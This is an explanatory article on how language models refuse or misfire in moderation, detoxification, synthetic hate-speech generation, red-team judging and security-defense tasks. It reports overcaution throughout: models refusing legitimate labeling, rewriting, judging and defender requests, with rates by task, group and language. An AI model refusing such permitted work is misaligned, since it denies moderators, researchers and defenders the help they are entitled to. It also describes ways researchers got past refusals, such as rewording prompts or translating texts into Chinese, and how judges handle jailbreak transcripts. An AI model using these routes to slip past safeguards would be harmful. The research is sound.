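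The published counts show that the prosecutor could not have removed many refusals by dismissing posts before GPT-5 saw them. All 174 dismissed posts were entirely harmless, and GPT-5 had originally refused only one post of that kind.

Refusals also fell without a long debate or a strong defense. All 66 posts of the most-refused kind got just one accusation and one reply, and refusals on them still fell from 44 to 8. On posts that paired hateful text with a harmless picture and really were hateful, refusals fell from 35 to 3, even though the defender had little to argue.

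The remaining possible explanations are the judge's role and the supplied analysis. Someone could separate them by giving GPT-5 the judge's instructions without any arguments, and then the arguments with the original instructions. Sun and colleagues ran neither test. They compared versions of the procedure, but they used Qwen models as the judge and measured accuracy.

The other models' results don't help here, because those models had almost no refusals under the old procedure. Their refusals rose slightly under the new one, to between 6 and 10, apparently because Qwen's service rejected six posts before any judge saw them. Those six are probably also among GPT-5's 77 refusals.

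A moderator can still use the result without knowing its cause, but this takes several model calls per post. Trying a few labeled examples first would take less compute. Such examples eliminated refusals in Llama-3-8B, but Sun and colleagues didn't try them on GPT-5.

### Over-flagging

Sun and colleagues left refused posts out of their accuracy figures, which favors a model that refuses hard cases. On that basis GPT-5's accuracy rose from 80.5% as a classifier to 86.9% as a judge. With refusals counted as errors, it rose from 62.6% to 81.2%.

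A low refusal rate can be just as misleading. In 289 of the posts, either the text or the picture is hateful but the post as a whole isn't, for example because the writer is condemning a hateful meme. The reported accuracies and refusal counts imply these outcomes:

| Model and role | Correct | Over-flagged | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, classifier | 105 | 184 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, judge | 211 | 77 | 1 |
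| GPT-5, classifier | 125 | 100 | 64 |
| GPT-5, judge | 242 | 31 | 16 |

As a classifier, GPT-4o refused none of these posts but wrongly labeled 184 of them hateful. GPT-5 classified more of the posts correctly, although GPT-4o looks like the better moderator if only refusals are counted. Language models wrote many of the texts in this dataset, so the rates for ordinary posts may differ.

A moderator can easily spot a refusal and send the post to a person, but a false flag looks like any other label, so an innocent user may lose a post.

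*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* tested whether offensive words cause the false flags. The researchers took comments that people had judged benign from three datasets and asked GPT-4o whether each was toxic. It flagged between 36% and 73% of the comments that contained offensive words, depending on the dataset, and between 6% and 8% of those that didn't. But comments without offensive words were so much more common that they made up about 42% of all the false flags, which a filter for offensive words would miss.

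Asking for a score from 1 to 5 and flagging only 4 or 5 lowered the error rates to between 17% and 57% for comments with offensive words and to 3% or less for those without. The test used only benign comments, so it didn't measure how many toxic ones the stricter threshold would have missed.

To look for other causes, the researchers asked three models to imagine who had written each wrongly flagged comment and in what situation. They compared the answers with those for comments the models had correctly passed. Politics, debate and conspiracy stood out most in the scenarios for the wrongly flagged comments. GPT-4 Turbo made the fewest false flags, but its false flags had the strongest link to these topics. The models wrote the scenarios separately from their judgments, so the imagined politics may not have caused the flags.

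The prompts in that study had no written policy or labeled examples. A policy that defines "toxic" and includes some heated but acceptable political comments as near misses might remove many of these errors. The Mastodon results are some evidence for this, since false flags there fell from 22.4% to 1.9% once the examples came with reasons.

### When a filter reads the examples

A separate classifier may wrongly flag examples that the model itself handles well. In *The omni moderation api flags examples*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes a system message with labeled examples. One was a first-person statement of suicidal intent, labeled as prohibited self-harm. According to the user, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free service that scores text for harm, flagged the whole prompt as self-harm.

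This is one user's report, and nobody in the thread confirmed it. The only person who replied asked how the user had passed the examples to the service, and the user never answered.

OpenAI's *Moderation* guide suggests a likely explanation. It lists 13 fixed categories that the endpoint scores text against, including one for statements in which the speaker intends self-harm. Read literally, the user's example belongs in that category. The guide describes no way to supply a policy or mark a passage as an example, and the endpoint scores how harmful the content is without considering the prompt's purpose.

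The guide's sample requests put only the text to classify in the input field. According to OpenAI's reference page, the field also accepts a list of texts, so a developer can submit several posts as separate items. The labeled examples belong in the prompt of a model that can follow a policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. If the forum user sent the whole system message to the endpoint, the flag was the expected result.

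Developers can also request moderation scores along with a model's answer, which could bring the problem back because the scores cover the model's input as well as its output. The scores leave out some material, such as descriptions of software tools, but the guide doesn't mention system messages, so labeled examples placed there may well be scored.

A flag doesn't stop the model from answering, and OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals, not automatic decisions to block. A developer who blocks every flagged input could easily disable their own moderation tool. Checking only the output would be safer when the answer is a rule number. It would work less well if the model also explains its decision, because the guide warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag when it discusses harmful content.

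## Building toxicity classifiers and rewriting hate speech

Asking a large model about every post is slow and expensive, so a platform may prefer to train a small classifier to score them. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) timed one such classifier at 520 posts per second on a single graphics processor, about 96 times as fast as Claude Opus 4.6 in their setup. But a small classifier has to learn from thousands of examples, which engineers can use a large model to prepare.

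### Three kinds of training data

| Training data | What the large model reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled posts | A real post | A label |
| Toxic and neutral pairs | A real toxic post | A polite version of it |
| Synthetic toxic posts | A description of what is missing, sometimes with real examples | A new toxic post |

A toxicity classifier learns which posts to flag from labeled examples. Developers use pairs of toxic posts and polite versions mainly to train detoxifiers, which suggest more polite wording, but a classifier can also learn from these pairs how a toxic post differs from a polite one on the same subject.

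Synthetic posts fill gaps in the data used to train toxicity classifiers. In HateXplain, a widely used collection of posts from Twitter and Gab, the three most common target groups account for 44.4% of the labeled posts and the ten least common for 2.7%. A classifier trained on it therefore has very few examples of hate aimed at those ten groups to learn from.

Only generating synthetic posts requires the model to write new harmful text, which OpenAI's rules bar even for research. Labeling and rewriting are harmless tasks that involve harmful content.

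The same model can respond very differently to writing and classification tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a usable text for only 20.1% of the writing prompts in *PersonaHate*, but 99.975% of its answers were usable when it later classified existing posts. Claude 3 Haiku produced a usable text for 12.3% of the writing prompts, yet it was one of six judges that labeled the finished collection of 791,283 texts.

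Models can still refuse when asked for more than a label. *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* (2025) used models to clean up and explain toxic comments and hateful memes, so that a classifier could learn from the explanations. The models often refused a simple request, and one objected that an explanation could "further amplify or spread harmful stereotypes". The researchers had to reword the request to say that the offensive parts should stay in.

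### Refusals in detoxification

Im and colleagues found false refusal rates of about 3% to 32% when they asked language models to detoxify roughly 47,000 English texts from three datasets. Each prompt contained only one text and no worked examples, so the results aren't evidence about many-shot prompts.

Refusal rates depended heavily on the dataset, so an engineer can't assume that a model's rate on one will hold for another. Mixtral, an open model, had the lowest rate of the nine models on ParaDetox (3.7%) and the highest on HateXplain (32.5%). Im and colleagues suspect that HateXplain causes more refusals because its posts name more identity groups.

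Another model, Phi-4, labeled which answers were refusals. Its labels matched the human consensus on 87% of a sample of 200 answers, so a gap of a few percentage points between two models may just be labeling error.

The refused texts usually scored above their dataset's average on an automatic measure of toxicity. Length and grammatical complexity made little difference. Im and colleagues conclude that swear words matter less than overall toxicity, because they appeared in only about half of the refused texts from Davidson, the third English dataset, and about a fifth of those from HateXplain.

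Those shares are hard to interpret by themselves. If half of all Davidson texts contain swear words, swearing made no difference to refusals there. If only a quarter do, texts with swear words were twice as common among the refusals as in the dataset.

### The bias ratio

Im and colleagues make exactly this comparison for the groups that hateful texts target. For each category c, such as nationality or religion, they compute

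R_c = (share of refused texts that fall in c) / (share of all texts that fall in c)

A ratio above 1 means that the category is overrepresented among the refusals.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 texts, of which 1,000 (10%) target a nationality. If a model refuses 1,000 of the texts, and 163 of those (16.3%) target a nationality, the bias ratio is 16.3 / 10 = 1.63.

R_c also equals the category's refusal rate divided by the overall refusal rate. In this example, the model refused 163 of the 1,000 nationality texts, or 16.3%, compared with 10% of all texts. The equality is only approximate for the real data, where one text can count toward several categories.

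The ratio for nationality averaged 1.63 across the nine models and three English datasets. It was 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology, and lowest for gender and sex, at 0.81. At these ratios, a model that refused 10% of all texts would refuse about 16% of those targeting a nationality and 8% of those targeting people by gender or sex.

The averages combine models that differed widely. The ratio for nationality ran from 1.22 for Llama 3 8B to 1.94 for Mistral 7B. For sexual orientation, GPT-4o mini refused texts more than average (1.43), while Mixtral refused them less (0.70).

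A high ratio doesn't prove that the target caused the refusals. If texts about nationality are more toxic than the rest, a model that reacted only to toxicity would still have a ratio above 1. To separate the effect of the target from that of toxicity, a researcher would have to compare equally toxic texts, or change only the group named in each text.

Im and colleagues also tested five of the models on French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Korean texts. Refusal rates were mostly lower than in English, but Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of the Spanish texts. GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of the Chinese texts. Im and colleagues think the rates for Chinese were low probably because the models failed to recognize the hate. The datasets differ in more than language, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language.

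Translating HateXplain texts into Chinese before GPT-4o mini rewrote them, then translating the results back into English, cut the model's refusal rate from 11.78% to 1.09%. This is evidence that refusals depend on a text's language as well as its meaning.

### Making pairs from real toxic posts

In *SynthDetoxM*, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) built a training set of 16,000 detoxification pairs in German, French, Spanish and Russian. They took toxic posts from existing datasets and had nine open models write a neutral version of each. The prompts included examples of toxic sentences with polite rewrites, chosen from a pool of about ten per language. These prompts are closer to the labeling prompt than a prompt with a single text would be, but they still contain far fewer than 200 examples.

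The researchers removed refusals with a classifier trained to recognize them. They then ranked the remaining rewrites by multiplying a politeness score by a score for similarity to the original post. A refusal that the classifier missed would be polite but unlike the original, so it would rank low. Several models rewrote the posts, so if one refused, another's rewrite could still be used for the pair.

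They tested the pairs by training a detoxifier on them and scoring its rewrites with the joint score

J = (1/n) Σ STA · SIM · FL

Here n is the number of test texts, STA measures how non-toxic a rewrite is, SIM measures how well it keeps the original meaning, and FL measures how fluent it is. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the three are multiplied, so a rewrite has to do reasonably well on all of them to get a high overall score.

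In Spanish, a detoxifier scored about 0.34 when trained on 400 human-written pairs per language, about 0.41 when trained on the same number of synthetic pairs, and 0.47 when trained on all the synthetic pairs. German and Russian also improved, though the paper's two sets of results differ on how much. The models' refusals evidently didn't prevent the researchers from building a useful dataset, at least when they could choose among several open models.

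### Writing new toxic posts

Synthetic toxic posts are harder to get, and a prompt for them may look more like an attack. If an engineer includes real toxic posts as examples of what to write, those posts are the demonstrations' outputs, as they are in the imitation prompt.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues sent the same 155,380 prompts to eight models to collect text about 34 identity groups. Half the prompts asked for positive views of a group and half for negative ones. A usable answer counted as hateful if at least four of the six judges voted that it was. Multiplying the two published rates gives each model's yield.

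| Model | Usable answers | Hateful share of those | Hateful texts per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.3% | 4.3% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.1% | 3.9% | 8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.5% | 3.6% | 25 |
| Five open models | 67.1–99.2% | 15.1–18.7% | 109–186 |

GPT-4o mini answered about as often as some of the open models, but its answers were hateful much less often. An engineer who looked only at its refusal rate would expect far more usable data than it produced. Part of the difference may come from the judging, since all three commercial models in the table judged their own output as well as the other models', but the judges' vote agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87% of a sample of 400 texts. All of these models are old by late 2026.

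A second check found that 8.6% of outputs looked usable but were hidden refusals, such as text that discussed hate speech in general terms without producing any. *Limited Effectiveness of LLM-based Data Augmentation for COVID-19 Misinformation Stance Detection* (2025) describes a similar problem, called task flipping, in which the model answers but changes the task. This can be worse than a refusal because, if a model writes a rebuttal when asked for a false claim and nobody notices, the rebuttal enters the training set with the wrong label. The study's synthetic data improved the final classifier little or not at all, and cheaper methods often did better.

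The data from *PersonaHate* was more useful. A small classifier trained only on this data averaged an F1 score of 77.5% across four test sets, compared with 73.6% for OpenAI's moderation endpoint and 78.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. However, the classifier scored 88.9% on one of those sets, which is itself machine-written. On the three human-written sets it averaged 73.7%, while an older classifier trained on 13 existing hate speech datasets averaged 77.1%.

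Synthetic data may help most with new kinds of hate, for which few real examples exist. Zhang, Yang and colleagues made 540 examples about recent topics such as masks, vaccines and the war in Ukraine. Training Llama-3.1-8B on them raised its F1 score on real posts about such topics from 61.0% to 76.7%.

### What safer and less restricted models add

Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026), in *ToxiGAN*, compared several sources of extra toxic examples. They kept half of the labeled posts in each of four datasets, replaced the other half with data from each source in turn, and trained two standard classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives the average F1 score on the toxic classes.

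| Source of the extra examples | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 46.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.7 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4o | 43.9 | 47.0 |
| Mistral, shown five real examples | 45.5 | 47.9 |
| Real posts translated to German and back | 45.6 | 47.2 |
| ToxiGAN | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| The real posts that were set aside | 46.4 | 48.8 |

Both classifiers performed slightly worse with GPT-4.1's examples than with no extra data. Li and colleagues suspect that safety training led the GPT models to write fluent but watered-down text. Mistral, which has looser restrictions, did somewhat better. But Mistral's prompts contained real toxic posts and the GPT models' prompts followed a different method, so the prompts could also explain the difference.

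ToxiGAN uses a large language model only to write neutral posts in the style of the dataset. The model never has to read or write anything toxic, so there is no reason for it to refuse. A much smaller generator writes the toxic posts. It first learns from real toxic posts, and its training then alternates between moving its output away from the neutral posts in meaning and making that output harder to distinguish from real toxic posts.

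ToxiGAN had the best average of all the synthetic sources, but its gains were small. Translating real posts to German and back improved BERT more than half as much as ToxiGAN did, with far less work.

Another option is to use models that don't refuse. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, modified open models to rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones. They trained detoxifiers on the resulting pairs and tested them on human-written toxic text. A detoxifier trained on human-written pairs had a joint score of 0.481. When the toxic sentences in the training pairs were synthetic, scores ranged from 0.428 to 0.459 with neutral sentences from ParaDetox, and from 0.322 to 0.362 with negative film reviews as the starting text.

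Pletenev and colleagues blame a lack of variety. In one synthetic dataset, a single swear word appeared 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times. But variety can't be the whole explanation. A set based on film reviews contained 386 different insults, almost as many as the 390 in the human data, yet its detoxifier scored only 0.338, while the detoxifier for another set with 293 insults scored 0.451. For the film reviews, the larger problem was that adding insults distorted the original meaning.

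Removing refusals thus supplied the missing data, but that data was not as good as human writing. *SynthDetoxM* got better results from models that wrote only the neutral halves. The comparison is not conclusive, because the two studies used different languages and the human-written English set was much larger than the 400 pairs per language available to Moskovskiy and colleagues. Still, an engineer who needs pairs has good reason to start from real toxic posts, because the model is less likely to refuse and the toxic half keeps the variety of human abuse.

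### Uneven refusals between groups

When an engineer needs synthetic hate speech, refusals may affect which groups it covers. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this by changing only the group named in a request. They wrote 800 templates asking for harmful text and filled each one with each of 41 groups in turn, making 32,800 prompts, which they tested on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3.1-70B.

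On average, the models refused most often when the target was Mexican, transgender or Jewish people. They refused least often for Americans, Canadians and French people among the nationalities, for men and women among the genders, and for Taoists among the religions. Unlike the other models, GPT-4o showed no statistically significant differences by gender.

These requests were for new harmful text, so the refusals weren't false refusals in the sense used for detoxification. But they were uneven, which could skew a dataset. Suppose an engineer asks for 1,000 hateful posts about each of two groups, and the model refuses 90% of the requests for one and 60% for the other. The dataset then has 100 posts about the first group and 400 about the second, and a classifier trained on it might miss more hate against the first. This is an inference from Khorramrouz and Levy's refusal rates, since they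 didn't build a dataset or train a classifier.

An engineer can even out the number of examples per group by collecting more than needed and discarding the surplus. Zhang, Yang and colleagues kept up to 1,000 hateful texts for each of 34 groups, and needed over 1.2 million prompts to get 33,726 of a possible 34,000. They also found that generating the data with eight models instead of one raised a classifier's average F1 by 3.9 points when the training set was held at 10,000 examples. Using several models makes the dataset less dependent on any one model's refusals.

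A dataset can have the same number of examples about each group but differ in how severe they are. If a model writes only mild insults about one group and violent threats about another, a classifier trained on the dataset can miss threats against the first group. To catch this, an engineer would have to compare the severity of the surviving examples for each group.

### When refused posts disappear from a study

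Refusals can also affect research that isn't about refusals. For *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to polish posts on contested topics such as abortion and feminism, and measured whether the edits shifted the opinions expressed. The models refused to edit a few of the offensive posts, and the researchers removed these cases from the analysis to avoid biasing the results.

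This removed less than 2% of the edited posts for eight of the models, including the recent gpt-5.6-luna at 0.45%, and 8.89% for gpt-oss-20b. These rates aren't directly comparable with those for detoxification, because most of the posts weren't hate speech and because Tsirtsis and colleagues counted a moralizing post as a valid edit, whereas Im and colleagues would have counted it as a refusal.

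Dropping refused posts is reasonable, since a refusal contains no edited opinion to measure. But it can introduce a bias of its own if the refused posts differ from the others. Let f be the share of posts refused, b_a the average shift in opinion for the answered posts and b_r the shift that the refused ones would have had. Leaving out the refused posts changes the measured average by

b_a − [(1 − f) b_a + f b_r] = f (b_a − b_r)

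Opinions in the study run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). If the two shifts differed by 0.2, the error would be about 0.018 for gpt-oss-20b and less than 0.001 for gpt-5.6-luna. Neither error would change the study's broad conclusions. The error for a single topic could be much larger, though, if most of the refusals were on that topic. Researchers who drop refused posts could guard against this by publishing refusal rates for each topic and each side of the debate, as well as for each model.

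## Judging red-team transcripts

Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to get harmful answers out of it. The testers then have to work out from the transcripts which attempts succeeded. They often give this job to a second model, called a judge, which scores each answer. The judge may also sort the transcripts by type of harm or summarize what went wrong.

Testers use automated judges because there are too many transcripts for people to read. One of the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had run a contest that produced more than two million chats. Early studies searched the answers for stock refusal phrases. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) explains that this test is weak because an answer can contain no refusal and still give the attacker nothing useful. Many researchers now have a language model judge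 the answers using a written scoring guide.

### The closest honest match to an attack

Suppose an analyst pastes 200 red-team exchanges into a prompt and asks which answers complied. Each exchange is a harmful question followed by a model's answer, and if the red team did well, many of the answers are compliant. A many-shot attack also consists of harmful questions followed by compliant answers. Unlike the hateful posts in the labeling prompt, which people wrote, the harmful text here includes an assistant's replies.

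As in the labeling prompt, a label after each exchange would teach the model to produce labels. Without labels, the only repeated pattern is a harmful question followed by a harmful answer, and only the instructions show that the task is analysis.

The judge needs to see the full answers, even though deleting them would make the prompt safer, because the same question can get a refusal from one model and full instructions from another. The first lines aren't enough, since practitioners reported in the interviews that some answers open with a refusal and then comply. One of them also pointed out that a model may answer a question about bombs with fictional instructions that pose no real risk. The judge needs the details to tell those from working instructions, and the details are the most harmful part of the transcript.

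Most published tests of judges use one exchange at a time, so they don't measure how a judge would handle 200 at once. In these tests, some judges refuse to judge even a single exchange.

### Gemini's blocked judgments

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots give more restricted answers on their public websites than through the programming interfaces (APIs) developers use. They put 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both channels. The statements ranged from a question about Tiananmen Square to a request for help killing a country's leader. A judge then read each statement with its two answers and chose one of four labels to indicate which answer was more restricted.

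The researchers had planned to use Gemini 2.5 Flash as one of the judges, but it "automatically blocked all of our attempts to judge moderation", citing safety reasons. They don't say how many attempts they made, or whether the model refused or a separate filter stopped the requests, though "automatically" weakly suggests a filter. Gemini had already responded to the same statements through the API, with answers averaging 2,333 characters, so the statements alone evidently didn't always trigger a block.

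Lipphardt and colleagues went ahead with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges, alongside two human annotators and a small classifier they had trained earlier. Both language models completed the task, but their results were very different. For ChatGPT, the human annotators rated the website's answer as more restricted in 3% of cases, compared with 18% for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The choice of replacement can therefore change a study's findings when one judge is unavailable.

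Gemini 2.5 Flash doesn't always block this kind of work. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) used it to judge whether answers fulfilled dangerous requests. The researchers checked 80 of its verdicts, chosen to include many borderline cases, and agreed with 91%. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) used both it and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score answers to harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. The block that Lipphardt and colleagues met may have come from their prompt, their account or the API's settings, but their study doesn't show which.

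### How often newer judges fail

The best recent figures come from *AfriGuard*, by Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026). They built a set of harmless and harmful requests in ten African languages, with English versions, and needed a judge to sort other models' responses into fixed categories, such as appropriate refusal or harmful assistance. They tried three candidates and counted the judgments that failed or were blocked.

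| Judge | Harmless requests, English | Harmless requests, African languages | Harmful requests, English | Harmful requests, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.4% | 10.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 0% | 5.2% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Claude Fable 5 failed so often that the researchers stopped testing it early to save money. They retried each blocked judgment up to three times, so temporary technical errors probably explain few of the failures. But the counts don't separate refusals by the model from blocks by a filter. The distinction matters because an analyst might get around a refusal by rewording the instructions, but probably can't reword evidence that triggers a filter.

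Gemini 3.8 Flash failed seven times as often on harmful requests in African languages as on the English versions. In the detoxification study by Im and colleagues, refusal rates were mostly lower outside English. The effect of language evidently depends on the model and the task, so a judge's performance in English may not predict its performance in other languages.

Failures like these can make a tested model look safer than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 red-team answers are harmful, and the judge fails to score 60% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest. It scores 40 harmful answers and 855 harmless ones. If the analyst ignores the missing scores, the measured rate of harm is 4.5% instead of the true 10%.

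An analyst may not notice that scores are missing. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) used a Claude model to score answers from six Portuguese-language models. The Claude model refused to score any answer to two of the six safety questions. The researchers attribute the refusals to a safety layer in the API, which returns them as normal responses rather than errors. They found the same gap in all eight earlier result files from this test.

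All six models lost the same two questions, so they were still compared on equal terms, but each safety score was now based on four answers. Menezes and colleagues changed their reports to show how many answers each score is based on and how often the judge refused. Any study that uses a judge on harmful material could do the same with little effort.

Filters can also cause much smaller gaps. In *RedVox* (2026), a red-teaming study of models that accept spoken requests, GPT-5.5 judged more than 62,000 responses. OpenAI's moderation service flagged about 300 of them (0.5%), leaving them unscored. The researchers read 50 of the 300 and found them all safe, so they labeled all 300 as safe refusals. The filter may have been reacting to the harmful requests, which the judge also had to read. If the 50 were a random sample, it is unlikely that more than about 18 of the 300 (6%) were unsafe, which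 would be too few to affect the results.

A red team can lose API access as well as individual scores. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* reported that OpenAI had banned their lab from its API for violating the usage terms, because the lab's study involved generating and evaluating harmful content. This is one person's account, but the risk gives researchers a reason to prefer judges they can run on their own computers.

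### Security defenders

People who defend computer networks have a similar problem. They may need a model to explain malicious code so they can stop an attack, but their questions use the same words as an attacker's.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from defenders in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all from 2024. Software searched the responses for typical refusal wording and counted vague, generic advice as a refusal.

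By this measure, the models refused 12.2% of the prompts. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama. It also varied a great deal by task:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weak points before an attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Defenders had no trouble getting help with logs, but they were refused 34.3% of the time when they asked for help with malware. This fits the idea that models react to how closely a request resembles an attack, since logs share little vocabulary with attacks. But the study doesn't report how many of the malware prompts included actual code. Some may only have asked how a technique works, so the 34.3% is not a refusal rate for pasted code.

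Prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. The words themselves are probably not the main cause. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals from different features of the prompts and measured accuracy by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Attack vocabulary and claims of authorization together scored only 0.572, while a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827.

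The models refused 21.8% of defenders' prompts that included a claim of authorization, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), and 11.6% of those without one. People may mention their authorization mainly when a request looks suspicious, which would produce a gap even if the phrase had no effect. To test this, the researchers reworded refused prompts to remove the claim, and the refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the phrase itself increases refusals, but some of the drop could be chance, because a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it on a second try.

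Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust claims of authorization because attackers make them too. Anyone can type such a claim, which is one argument for verified access programs, where a company checks users' identities separately from the prompt. The problem is worse for a defensive agent working alone, because it may be unable to rephrase a refused request and its instructions probably include a claim of authorization.

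### Judges trained to give a label

An analyst can avoid much of this by using a model trained only to judge. An early example is WildGuard, which Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WILDGUARD*, trained to answer three questions about an exchange:

1. Is the user's request harmful?
2. Is the response harmful?
3. Did the model refuse?

The third question is needed even when the second has been answered, because a harmless response can be either a refusal or real help. A model asked how to kill a Python process (stop a running program) might explain how, or it might refuse because it mistakes this for a request to help with violence. Both responses are harmless, so only the refusal label distinguishes them.

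WildGuard's training set had 86,759 items. For many of the requests, both harmful and harmless, Rao and colleagues included one response that refused and one that complied. WildGuard was therefore trained on thousands of harmful requests with compliant answers, and the correct output was always a set of labels. On a test built from the false-refusal benchmark XSTest, WildGuard's F1 score for detecting refusals was 92.8%, compared with 98.1% for GPT-4 and 71.0% for a keyword search.

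Asking for a fixed label reduces the conflict because the judge never has to produce harmful text, but this is not enough with a general model. Lipphardt and colleagues, Azime and colleagues, and Menezes and colleagues all asked for fixed labels or scores, and their judges still failed. A purpose-built judge is also trained on a task where refusing is never the right output, and if its weights are public, the analyst can run it without a provider's filter screening the transcripts.

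Researchers still use and build such judges. *RAS* (2026) used a small Mistral model, trained on the SORRY-Bench safety test, to mark each answer 1 if it complied with a harmful request and 0 if it didn't. After their trouble with general models, Azime and colleagues trained their own refusal detector. It reads a request and a response, with tags showing which is which, and classifies the response as a refusal or not. Those two labels are its only possible outputs, so it can't refuse the task. They report that it improved average performance by 43.9% over existing detectors.

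The detector's training data could be a serious problem for red-team work, because every harmless request came with a helpful response and every harmful request came with a refusal. A detector could classify all of these correctly by looking only at the request. It would then mislabel compliant answers to harmful requests as refusals, and those are the exchanges that matter most to a red team. The published results don't show whether this happened. On real model outputs, the detector found more refusals of harmful requests in African languages than an older detector did. The researchers suggest that its ability to read longer texts may be part of the reason, but judging by the request alone would also raise the count. Rao and colleagues' paired responses guard against this problem.

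Purpose-built judges can also be less accurate than general models. *RedVox* compared GPT-5.5 with Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a 2025 judge from Alibaba that sorts responses into safe, controversial and unsafe and also detects refusals. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human labels and 0 is chance agreement, GPT-5.5 scored 0.73 for refusals and 0.72 for safety, while Qwen3Guard scored 0.52 and 0.65. An analyst might therefore use a general model first and a purpose-built judge for whatever the general model won't score.

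The judge's labels also have to match what the red team counts as a failure. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) tested a toxicity classifier on 1,040 responses to attacks. The classifier flagged three, none of which were among the 48 successful attacks, because instructions for causing harm can be polite. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) describes a case where the right label depends on the policy. A model faithfully translated a harmful text, and one purpose-built judge labeled the translation safe while another labeled it unsafe. A red team that wants to count such translations as failures has to check that its judge labels them unsafe.

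Scoring exchanges one at a time also removes the long run of harmful examples that makes a transcript collection look like an attack. But it isn't enough for summarizing the collection. An analyst can count labels to find which kinds of request succeeded most often, but to describe what the answers had in common, a model has to read many harmful answers together, and a judge with two or three fixed outputs can't write that description.

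## Studying extremist language

Researchers who study extremist forums often need a model to explain what a word means. Extremist groups develop vocabularies that outsiders can't follow, and anyone who misreads a term may miss a threat. A model can work out what a term means from posts that use it, but those posts have to be in the prompt.

### A vocabulary made for insiders

In *IYKYK* (June 2025), de Kock, Talat and colleagues tested how well language models understand extremist vocabulary, which they call a cryptolect. Some of its terms are new words, and others are dogwhistles, ordinary words with a coded meaning that only the group recognizes. The researchers collected all 19.4 million public posts made up to November 2024 on two forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynist Incels.

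One post on the Incels forum describes a movie as "about normies roping and mentalcels going ER". On the forum, "roping" means suicide, and "going ER" means committing a mass murder of women, as Elliot Rodger did. Llama 3.3 translated the post as a description of average people forming romantic relationships and isolated people in extreme distress or rage. A moderator who relied on that translation would probably let the post through.

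To build a test, the researchers used software to pick from each forum 3,050 words whose usage suggested a special connection to the group. For each forum, a sociologist who specialized in its rhetoric then decided which words were real in-group language, based mainly on whether seeing the word somewhere neutral would make the sociologist more likely to think the writer belonged to the group. The sociologists identified 1,401 in-group terms for Incels and 399 for Stormfront. The rejected words made it possible to count false alarms.

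The models had three tasks:

- **Classification:** decide whether a given word is in-group language.
- **Retrieval:** list all the in-group words in a post.
- **Decoding:** define a word that the experts had confirmed as in-group language.

The researchers also varied how much the prompt explained, using four framings.

| Framing | What the model received |
|---|---|
| Definition | A short description of in-group language, and the word |
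| Instructions | Instructions that mention extremism and name the forum and its ideology, and the word |
| One example | The same instructions and word, with one forum post that uses it |
| Ten examples | The same instructions and word, with ten such posts |

These posts are evidence of how people use the word, much like the quotations in a dictionary. They are not demonstrations like the 200 decided cases in the labeling prompt, because none of them comes with a correct answer.

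### Recognizing coded words

Llama-3.3-70B was the best of the seven models at classification, with an F1 score of 80.0% on Incels and 64.4% on Stormfront. Full instructions improved F1 by about ten points over the bare definition on both forums.

The gap between the forums is partly due to the share of in-group terms in each test. A model that answered yes to every word would score 63% on Incels and 23% on Stormfront, so Llama beat this baseline by more on Stormfront than on Incels. Incels users also build many words from the same parts, such as "-cel" and "-maxx", which makes those words easy to spot. Without the 570 terms built this way, the best Incels score was 71.0%.

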